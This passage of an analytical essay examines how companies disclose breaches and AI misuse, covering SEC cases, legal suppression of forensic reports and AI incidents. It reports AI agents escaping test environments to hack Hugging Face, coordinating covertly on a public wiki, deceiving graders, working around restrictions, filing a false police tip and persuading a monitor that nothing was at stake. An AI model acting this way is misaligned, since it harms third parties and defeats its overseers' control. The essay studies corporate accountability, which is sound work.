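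| Mimecast | It had suffered an attack | Intruders had taken code and encrypted login details whose nature or quantity it left out | $990,000 |

The US government had blamed the SolarWinds hack on Russian intelligence, and being hacked by a foreign intelligence service is supposed to excuse the victim. According to the SEC, these companies still played down what had happened. Companies may not need that excuse if they can make a breach look small.

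The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* notes that the charges rested on negligence, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. Two SEC commissioners dissented, arguing that the omitted details were immaterial (Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*). Their objection is stronger for Avaya's 145 files than for Unisys, which described intrusions as hypothetical after it had already had two.

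Three of the four penalties were $1 million or less. Foerderer and Schuetz estimate that announcing a breach on a busy day instead of an average one reduces the median loss in market value by $262 million. Penalties of $1 million or less change the decision rule very little unless lawsuits and bad publicity come with them.

### Why there may be no report to find

After a serious breach, a company usually hires specialists to work out how the intruders got in. Their findings would be the best evidence of whether the breach could have been prevented, but lawyers often supervise the work and may prefer that nobody write the findings down.

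Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report, and about half routinely told them not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

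In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Companies have tried to bring investigators' reports under both protections by having a law firm hire the investigators. In 2020 and 2021, courts ordered the bank Capital One and the convenience store chain Rutter's to hand over such reports, and many lawyers, worried about lawsuits, concluded that it was safest not to have a report written.

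When investigators do write a report, lawyers help shape it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to stating in a report that a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers also discouraged putting recommendations in writing, because a company that followed only three of nine recommendations might look negligent after another breach.

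Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good than when it had been poor. One said that findings are sometimes "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". Written reports are therefore likely to overrepresent breaches that good security failed to stop. A researcher who relied on them would conclude that breaches are harder to prevent than they are, even if every report were accurate.

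Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot show how common a practice is, and they did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. Several of the lawyers they did interview argued that spoken advice was enough to repair a company's defences, though the investigators said lawyers often garbled the advice when passing it on. The lawyers have a duty to protect their clients, and a frank document can do a client great harm in court.

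There is no public evidence that AI companies limit their written findings in this way. Anthropic published a detailed account of its own mistakes after its July 2026 review. But legal advice now commonly leads to a short public account with no technical report behind it, so such an account isn't a reliable sign that the company has something unusual to hide.

### Which threats security firms publish

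Selection, the choice of which known cases to publish, affects reports even when the firm that writes them is not at fault. Security firms report on hackers who attacked other organisations, and have little reason to excuse the victims' defences. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which security firms wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71.

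Only 82 of the firms' reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, such as journalists, dissidents and charities, and only 22 made them the main subject. Eight covered the use of commercial spyware, although independent investigators had traced the equipment behind it to 51 countries by 2018. The researchers argued that firms prefer cases with a new technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker, because public reports are mostly advertisements for paid services, which charities rarely buy.

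Reporting also varied by the attacker's nationality. Of the 40 campaigns against civil society that the firms attributed to a state, they attributed 35 to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The centres are also selective, since they look for threats to civil society, and China, Russia and Iran may well be the most active attackers. Still, the comparison shows that the firms' reports omitted a large group of real attacks.

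The Russian group APT28 provides a closer test. Only 15 of the firms' 57 reports on it mentioned civil society, but one firm that counted the targets of an APT28 campaign in 2016 found that 36% were activists, journalists and similar people.

An AI company that publishes its "most notable and novel" cases chooses them by much the same standard as the security firms. Its threat reports are therefore likely to overrepresent skilled and state-backed attackers, whether or not it wants to avoid blame. A company could feature impressive attackers to advertise itself or to avoid blame, so the proportion of such cases in a report cannot show which motive it had.

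### Three AI cases that others made public

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of employees' discussions about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

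OpenAI treated the attacker's apparent unimportance as a reason not to disclose the theft. A company that wants to stay silent benefits from reaching that judgment. OpenAI may have been correct, but nobody outside the company could check while the theft was secret. The executives' reasoning also focused more on who the hacker was than on what the theft revealed about OpenAI's security, which would have interested anyone relying on the company to protect its models.

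In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that someone had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. The source was Gambit Security, an Israeli firm whose researchers had come across the attacker's conversations with the model. Claude objected at first but later complied. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts.

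That reply gave no reason for not publishing the case. Anthropic may have learned of the thefts from Gambit, in which case it had failed to detect them and had nothing to withhold. Or its own staff may have already found the accounts and chosen not to disclose them, perhaps only until an investigation ended. An outsider would need to know when Anthropic first flagged the accounts to tell which happened. The case also lacked the government link that had made GTG-1002 famous, since Gambit did not tie the attacker to any state.

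In the third case, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and banned the account, but had not told the police. The public learned this from the Wall Street Journal after the shooting.

OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It argued that reporting too many users would intrude on their privacy and could distress young people and their families. It later said that it would have reported the account under revised rules.

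Lawsuits describe the decision differently. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, reports claims that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia sued later that month over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges in its complaint that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, concern for the company's image contributed to its decision not to alert the police about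 a dangerous user, whereas if OpenAI is right, it applied a rule that turned out to be too narrow.

The journalist Mark Follman later obtained some of the conversations. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the model as advising "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it". By Follman's account, ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards, and in late September Follman was still seeking answers from OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). OpenAI's explanation had dealt with whether it should have called the police, but the public could not ask whether its model had helped the shooter until someone other than OpenAI published the conversations.

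The decision rule fits the Tumbler Ridge case badly, because in June 2025 there was no crime to expose and a report to the police would have been private. OpenAI's staff had to guess what one user would do, and a company that didn't care about its image could also have guessed wrong.

### What readers cannot work out without totals

Most of these disputes depend on an unknown figure, the total number of cases from which the reported ones come. Take the hidden attacks that Amir and colleagues counted. Leaving aside the attacks that companies called immaterial, companies hid 47 of 190, or 25%. But those 47 are only the hidden attacks that someone exposed, so the data are also consistent with higher rates. If outsiders expose half of all hidden attacks, companies hid 94 of 237, or 40%. If outsiders expose one in ten, companies hid 470 of 613, or 77%.

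Threat reports create the same difficulty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company bans 1,000 accounts in a year, 20 of them linked to governments, and publishes ten cases, six of which involve governments. State-backed attackers then make up 60% of the cases a reader sees, but only 2% of the banned accounts. Their share among all abusers may be higher than 2%, because skilled attackers are presumably harder to catch.

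Readers also cannot tell whether misuse is rising. If a company publishes five cases one year and 15 the next, the cause may be more misuse, more customers, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a company that looks harder for misuse will have more to report and seem worse than a rival that does not look.

Insurers need incident rates to set prices. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe the risk from advanced AI agents as largely unpriced and invisible in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and call on insurers to build a shared database of incidents. In an appendix, they compare an index of incidents with an index of AI use and discuss biases in both. Measuring incidents relative to use is better than only counting them, but it cannot correct for unreported incidents.

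Readers would need three numbers to judge OpenAI's threshold for calling the police: how many accounts its staff flagged for talk of violence, how many they thought the police should hear about, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. Passing over one of 10,000 vague warnings would be easier to defend than passing over one of ten urgent recommendations, since the police could not have investigated all 10,000. OpenAI can count the flags and the recommendations, but only the police and the courts are likely to know about most of the violence.

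## How companies describe incidents caused by their own models

When a company's own model does the damage, the company has no outside attacker to blame but still has to name a cause. Since 2025, AI companies have variously blamed a user, an employee, a partner, the model and an unlucky chain of events. Weiner's theory predicts that a company will prefer a cause outside itself and beyond its control. All five causes fit that description less well than a foreign spy does, and each leaves open what part the company played.

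### Causes that companies have named

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions and said that whoever made it had got around its code review. Three months earlier, an xAI co-founder had blamed a new employee for another embarrassing change to the instructions. A company can discipline and disown an employee who breaks the rules, but its controls are weak if one person can rewrite the instructions of a widely used chatbot. xAI effectively conceded this when it promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

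In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and cited his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It pointed to its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and all users from bypassing its safeguards. Defendants usually list every available defence at this stage, so the wording reflects legal habit as well as a wish to avoid blame. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is the hardest to accept, since teenagers often break the terms of popular websites.

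The table adds the causes that companies named in 2026.

| Named cause | Example | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A user | OpenAI on Adam Raine's death | Could the company have foreseen this use? |
| An employee | xAI on Grok's instructions | Why could one person make the change? |
| A partner | Anthropic on its test environment | Why did the company not check the partner's work? |
| The model | OpenAI on the Hugging Face intrusion | How did the company train and confine the model? |
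| An unlucky chain of events | OpenAI on the same intrusion | Which links did the company already know about? |

Companies often name several causes at once, and may change the emphasis as they learn more.

### When OpenAI and Hugging Face knew

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents (programs in which a model takes many steps by itself) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

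| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did | What Hugging Face or the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | After a security alert, staff traced the activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Nothing |
| July 5 to 7 | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of an internal software service, rebuilt it and resumed the tests | Nothing |
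| July 11 to 13 | No recorded alarm | Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unidentified AI agents |
| July 17 | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data | No culprit known |
| July 19 | A new alert led staff to investigate their own agents | No culprit known |
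| July 20 | Connected its agents to the intrusion | Hugging Face learned who was responsible |
| July 21 | Published its first statement | The public learned who was responsible |

OpenAI published its statement a day after linking the Hugging Face intrusion to itself. This was fast, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk by OpenAI to describe how the company made the link. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

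In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the July 19 alert, but the statement omitted Hugging Face's help in explaining it. The headline, which said that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident", described the company responsible and its victim as partners. The statement also did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. On July 24, Forlini (2026) noted in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI had not explained how failures in its controls might have allowed the attack. OpenAI had said that its findings were preliminary, and it may not yet have connected the earlier warnings to the intrusion.

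OpenAI also called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which is a sophistication claim about its own product. Hugging Face had a reason to agree, because its defences had also failed, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf spoke of a "sophisticated intrusion", according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI's claim has better evidence than most. The company reported that the agents had found several previously unknown software flaws, and that it had worked with JFrog, the software's maker, to reproduce them.

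### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

In its August report, OpenAI attributed the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which the test contained impossible tasks, the models persisted for a long time, and they influenced one another through messages.

The report contains good evidence that these events were not all rare or unexpected. Every full run of the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be "highly persistent", and it let some agents work far longer than its public products allow. A team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the staff who answered the June 27 alert knew about it too.

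A company's claim that an incident came from an unlucky combination of three conditions is much weaker if the company itself put two of them in place. If the conditions were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together once in a thousand tests. If two were always present, all three would occur together once in ten.

Accident researchers also expect serious accidents to have several causes. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological analysis of the year's AI incidents, cites research on hidden weaknesses that line up across layers of defence and on warnings that build up unrecognised over long periods. On this view, a confluence of events is normal in a disaster and is little evidence of whether anyone could have prevented it.

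In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should have triggered", which admits a lapse where "could" describes only a possibility. The summary also states that the incident "should never have occurred", so the softer wording in the report may only reflect a difference between drafters.

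OpenAI added that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, the company already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it failed to apply this safeguard to these tests.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI's agents had misbehaved outside its network before July. From May 24, they used DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, to swap answers and tips for the tests they were taking. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they made about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A volunteer moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco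 browsed the site in a way that looked human, and the agents stopped editing the next day.

The public learned of this on September 4 from Reuters and four outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective. OpenAI confirmed it a day later. If the visitors were OpenAI staff who understood what they saw, the company had known for about 11 weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

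OpenAI attributed its silence to how it had classified the event. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote, meaning that it reported such findings in research publications. It classified the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, so it informed the victim and the public within a day or so. The classification determined who heard about an event and how soon. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction because only the Hugging Face intrusion had security consequences for a third party. The wiki's moderator still had to deal with thousands of unwanted posts.

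The two cases also differed in that Hugging Face had already announced its intrusion, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had traced the wiki posts to the company. OpenAI's choices therefore fit either a rule of disclosing security breaches or a rule of disclosing what others are about to discover. Disclosing a breach that no outsider had noticed would be evidence for the first rule. OpenAI came close to doing this in its July 28 update, when it volunteered that its models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. This somewhat supports OpenAI's explanation, although Hugging Face's investigators had already come across one of the accounts.

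Reuters offered a less innocent explanation. Its sources said that OpenAI officials had kept the incident quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face, and that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, called this denial "quite narrow", but thought a cover-up made no sense when the evidence was on public websites. But the evidence had been public since May, and nobody had connected it with OpenAI until researchers went looking for AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. A company might reasonably have thought exposure was unlikely.

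On July 28, before the wiki became public, OpenAI said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion, which had compromised a whole platform. That statement is compatible with thousands of posts on a public wiki because it covers only events above a level that OpenAI chose, but readers can easily take it to mean that nothing else happened. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI directly about similar cases and that it had refused to answer.

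### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its July 30 report on Claude's break-ins during hacking tests, Anthropic said the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. Axios gave the same explanation near the top of its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Anthropic then contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's. It said that it had found its incidents through its own review, and that Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw. It judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic also stressed that Claude had used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which is the reverse of a sophistication claim. OpenAI described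 models that could defeat a strong barrier, while Anthropic described ordinary hacking through an open connection. Both descriptions can be accurate, and each makes a different part of the company's work look better.

By August 31 Anthropic had changed its view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. In July Anthropic had described the cause as a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner", but it now described a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". Anthropic wrote that its internal security had not contributed, but admitted in the same post that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and that its security work had missed evaluations.

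In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite "considerable evidence to the contrary". It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

Several experiments supported the change. Researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the most worrying incident to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model behind it. The copies recognised that the evidence came from a real system much more often than the original had. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. The newest model's decision to stop, which had given Anthropic "cautious optimism" in July, may have been luck.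 When researchers reran that test from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It had since widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases "of similar or worse severity".

A company's first explanation can keep circulating after the company corrects it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public database of AI incidents includes an AI-generated entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), that gives the misconfigured environments as the cause. That entry predates the September reassessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* came out after the reassessment but still says that the environment had "lied to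 the model by accident, and the model believed it", a claim Anthropic had just withdrawn.

Anthropic attributed the error to its wish to disclose quickly. This is plausible, since it published within a week of finding the incidents. But it could have left the question open and still published quickly, and it instead chose the answer that reflected better on its models. Its later correction was more thorough than outsiders could have forced, because they did not have the transcripts.

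### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October Anthropic reported a wider set of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The word "unintended" understates how serious one case was for the people involved. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the model had posed as a person who might have information.

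Anthropic informed the police of the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published a report two days later. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of all the cases as minimal. The police said their cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip was submitted.

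The delay includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. In the cases it disclosed in July, nearly all the delay came before detection. Anthropic took months to find the April break-in, then wrote to the victims within days. Before the summer, its automated review generally covered only a sample of test transcripts and took place after the fact. Slow detection deserves as much scrutiny as slow disclosure, because a company that does not look for incidents cannot be accused of hiding incidents it never found.

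According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Nobody intended it to contact the police about a murder, but anyone who lets a model act on random live pages should expect it to eventually reach a form whose submissions people take seriously. Calling the event an unintended action by the model emphasizes the last step over the decision to run the exercise on the live internet. Anthropic seems to have accepted this point, because it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

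### Whether "rogue" hides the company

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the Hugging Face case in terms many outlets used. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." The word "rogue" appears in neither that sentence nor OpenAI's July 21 statement, so in this case it came from the press. But OpenAI did describe the models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths", which could easily lead a reader to think of them as "rogue".

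Critics object that such language treats a product as the culprit. The models were doing hacking exercises that OpenAI had set, with some safeguards switched off. McKerchar, an executive at Sophos, called the case more of a containment story than an attacker story, though Sophos sells conventional security and has an interest in that view. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argued that the agents' 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and advised separating what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. OODA Loop's *What Happened* blames OpenAI's training decisions. During ordinary training, in which OpenAI had not asked them to hack, agents had begun sharing ways to cheat, and the training then reinforced the behaviour.

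Lemieux and Abouzeid also object to "misalignment". They call it the developer's word and say it limits attention to the developer and its model, leaving out the websites, software registries and victims whose controls also failed. They prefer "deviant", which describes a departure from rules without implying criminal intent. Their wider view is not necessarily harder on AI companies, which might welcome a description that assigns some of the responsibility to their victims.

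The opposing argument is that people who talk only about containment are ignoring an important discovery. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few seemed ready to acknowledge what it meant for an AI system to design and carry out such an attack without human direction. (The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.) The agents' written reasoning supports the view that the models' behaviour matters. One reasoned "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but continued after another agent approved. Others on the same message board refused to take part, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't."

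Experiments by the companies suggest that both the model and its setting affect harmful behavior. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation and tested different models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Since the setting was the same, the difference came from the models. OpenAI changed the setting and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

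In a third test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access during hacking exercises. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the models took 19 unapproved actions across 10 of 122 runs, such as inventing identities to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Because the internet access was intentional, a misconfigured test environment cannot explain those actions.

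The model and the setting were both causes, and the company largely controls both, since it trains the model and decides where to run it. "Rogue" is misleading if it suggests that the behaviour had no cause. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the main model's training and that training had rewarded some of it. A company that repaired only its test environments would still have a model inclined to misbehave in the next poorly sealed environment.

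### Damaging facts that companies volunteered

Both companies published facts that a company concerned only with avoiding blame would have left out. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had let the June test continue and that some models had tried to deceive the programs that graded them. On July 28, it had said that no model planned for release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face, which was accurate as far as anyone knows. The August report added that on July 19, agents using a relative of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model had gained control of part of the company's own network.

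Anthropic volunteered more about its training. It had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. During a month-long freeze in the spring, it flagged problems in more than 10% of its training environments. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In September it added that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

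Casar, who had also written to Anthropic, replied that while the company withheld the logs, "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" its assurance that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the July incidents. Anthropic later tested the claim itself and reported that the filters on one released model would have blocked the three main incidents, while the filters for its coding tool would have blocked two. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check part of its analysis.

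Some of these candid disclosures came when outsiders were about to see the records anyway. Anthropic found the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent research organisation, and OpenAI published its technical report on the same day that METR and another group published theirs. A company benefits from being the first to admit what others may soon find. This incentive is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's disclosures about its training, because Anthropic had found those problems and begun repairing them months before any of the incidents became public. But it did present the repairs as a likely reason that its models had not done worse.

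## Telling blame avoidance apart from other motives

Companies have reasons other than avoiding blame to publish dramatic reports. An AI company may want to advertise a powerful model, persuade lawmakers to regulate AI or restrict exports, make itself useful to security agencies, or warn the public about a danger it believes is real. It may also have misread thin evidence. Any of these could produce a report about a formidable foreign attacker.

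### What each motive predicts

The table lists what each motive would lead a company to publish. A dagger marks a prediction that few of the other motives share.

| Motive | Attacker's skill | Model's role | Safeguard failures | Technical evidence | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blame | High | Small, easily replaced † | Few and vague | Mostly about the attacker | Rare unless outsiders force them |
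| Advertising the model | Any, but a novice is best † | Large | Few, each already fixed | Little | Slow if they make the model look weaker |
| Arguing for regulation or export controls | High, often Chinese | Large and dangerous | Some, to show that companies cannot cope alone † | Figures on scale | Slow if they weaken the policy argument |
| Courting security agencies | High, from a rival state | Matters less than what the company can see † | Few in public | Mostly shared privately † | Mostly private |
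| Sincere alarm | As found, even if low | As found, with its limits † | Admitted in useful detail † | As much as is safe | Prompt, even if embarrassing † |
| Honest error | Too high or too low | Too large or too small | Whatever the company knows | Thin | As often against the company as in its favour † |

The best way to distinguish blame avoidance from advertising is to look at how a report describes the model's role. A company avoiding blame wants readers to think the attacker would have managed without its model, while a company advertising its model wants them to think the attacker needed it.

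Suppose, with invented figures, that a company avoiding blame would describe a formidable attacker in 80% of its cases, and a sincerely alarmed company would do so in 70%. That description would favour blame avoidance by only 8 to 7. If the first company would play down the model's role in 60% of its cases and the second in 20%, a report that plays it down would favour blame avoidance by 3 to 1.

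A company can also have several motives at once. Its investigators may be alarmed while its press office looks for a good story and its lobbyists look for an argument.

### Marketing and lobbying

The day after Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign, Jones (2025) argued in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that AI marketing works better the more apocalyptic it is. In Jones's view, the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model suggested that Anthropic was ahead, and earlier disclosures had strengthened its reputation for transparency. Jones also noted that scandals can put customers off and that Anthropic's vagueness had caused some backlash.

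Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses on technology, agrees in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* that such reports are partly marketing. Lack of trust is a major obstacle to selling AI to businesses, and a threat report shows customers that the company detected the abuse, stopped it and added protections. A failure the company has not yet fixed fits poorly in a report written for that purpose.

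The clearest evidence of lobbying is in a post about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same post argued for American controls on exports of advanced chips. Anthropic argued that rapid progress by Chinese developers does not show that the controls are failing, because much of this progress came from copying American models, and copying on such a scale itself requires advanced chips.

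In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with export controls on computing power. Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, said in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that querying a model over the internet does not count as exporting it. Existing controls therefore do not cover what Anthropic complained about.

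Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that the accusation could make Anthropic look strategically important, but investors would probably worry more about whether rivals could copy its product. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thought the accusation might instead prove Claude's value as the original. If Ritter is right, the accusation was a poor way to attract investors, so lobbying or sincere concern is a better explanation.

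*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng calling the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic to hold China back. Tian correctly said that distillation is common throughout the industry, but this does not answer the allegation about fake accounts. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months later.

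According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, when it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The public accusation by three US agencies in September further supported Anthropic's claim, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. The claim seems largely true, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it.

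### Counting the September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains 44 cases: ten of surveillance, nine of influence campaigns, seven of distillation, six of cyber operations, six of weapons projects, five of biological research and one of dating-app fraud.

In the count below, each operation with its own label or number is one case, however many accounts or teams it involved. An actor is state-linked if Anthropic wrote that it belonged to, worked for, supplied or was aligned with a government, or that a state backed its research. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance system therefore counts as state-linked. Criminals are actors who took money by theft, extortion or fraud. Commercial actors are companies that sold influence or surveillance, or that copied Claude to train their own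 models. The rest are individuals and independent groups, including an Iranian opposition movement and a weapons cell in northern Yemen.

A confidence level counts only if it concerns who was responsible. A safeguard failure counts only if Anthropic wrote that its safeguards had let harmful requests through or worked inconsistently. The phrase "we identified" is not enough to count for discovery, because it leaves unclear whether the company or someone else noticed the activity first.

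| Type of actor | Cases | Confidence level given | Safeguard failure stated | Company found it | Outside tip | Discovery not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked | 21 | 3 high, 1 medium, 1 low | 2 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Criminal | 4 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Commercial | 10 | 7 high | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Individual or independent group | 9 | None | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 44 | 10 high, 1 medium, 1 low | 4 | 12 | 2 | 30 |

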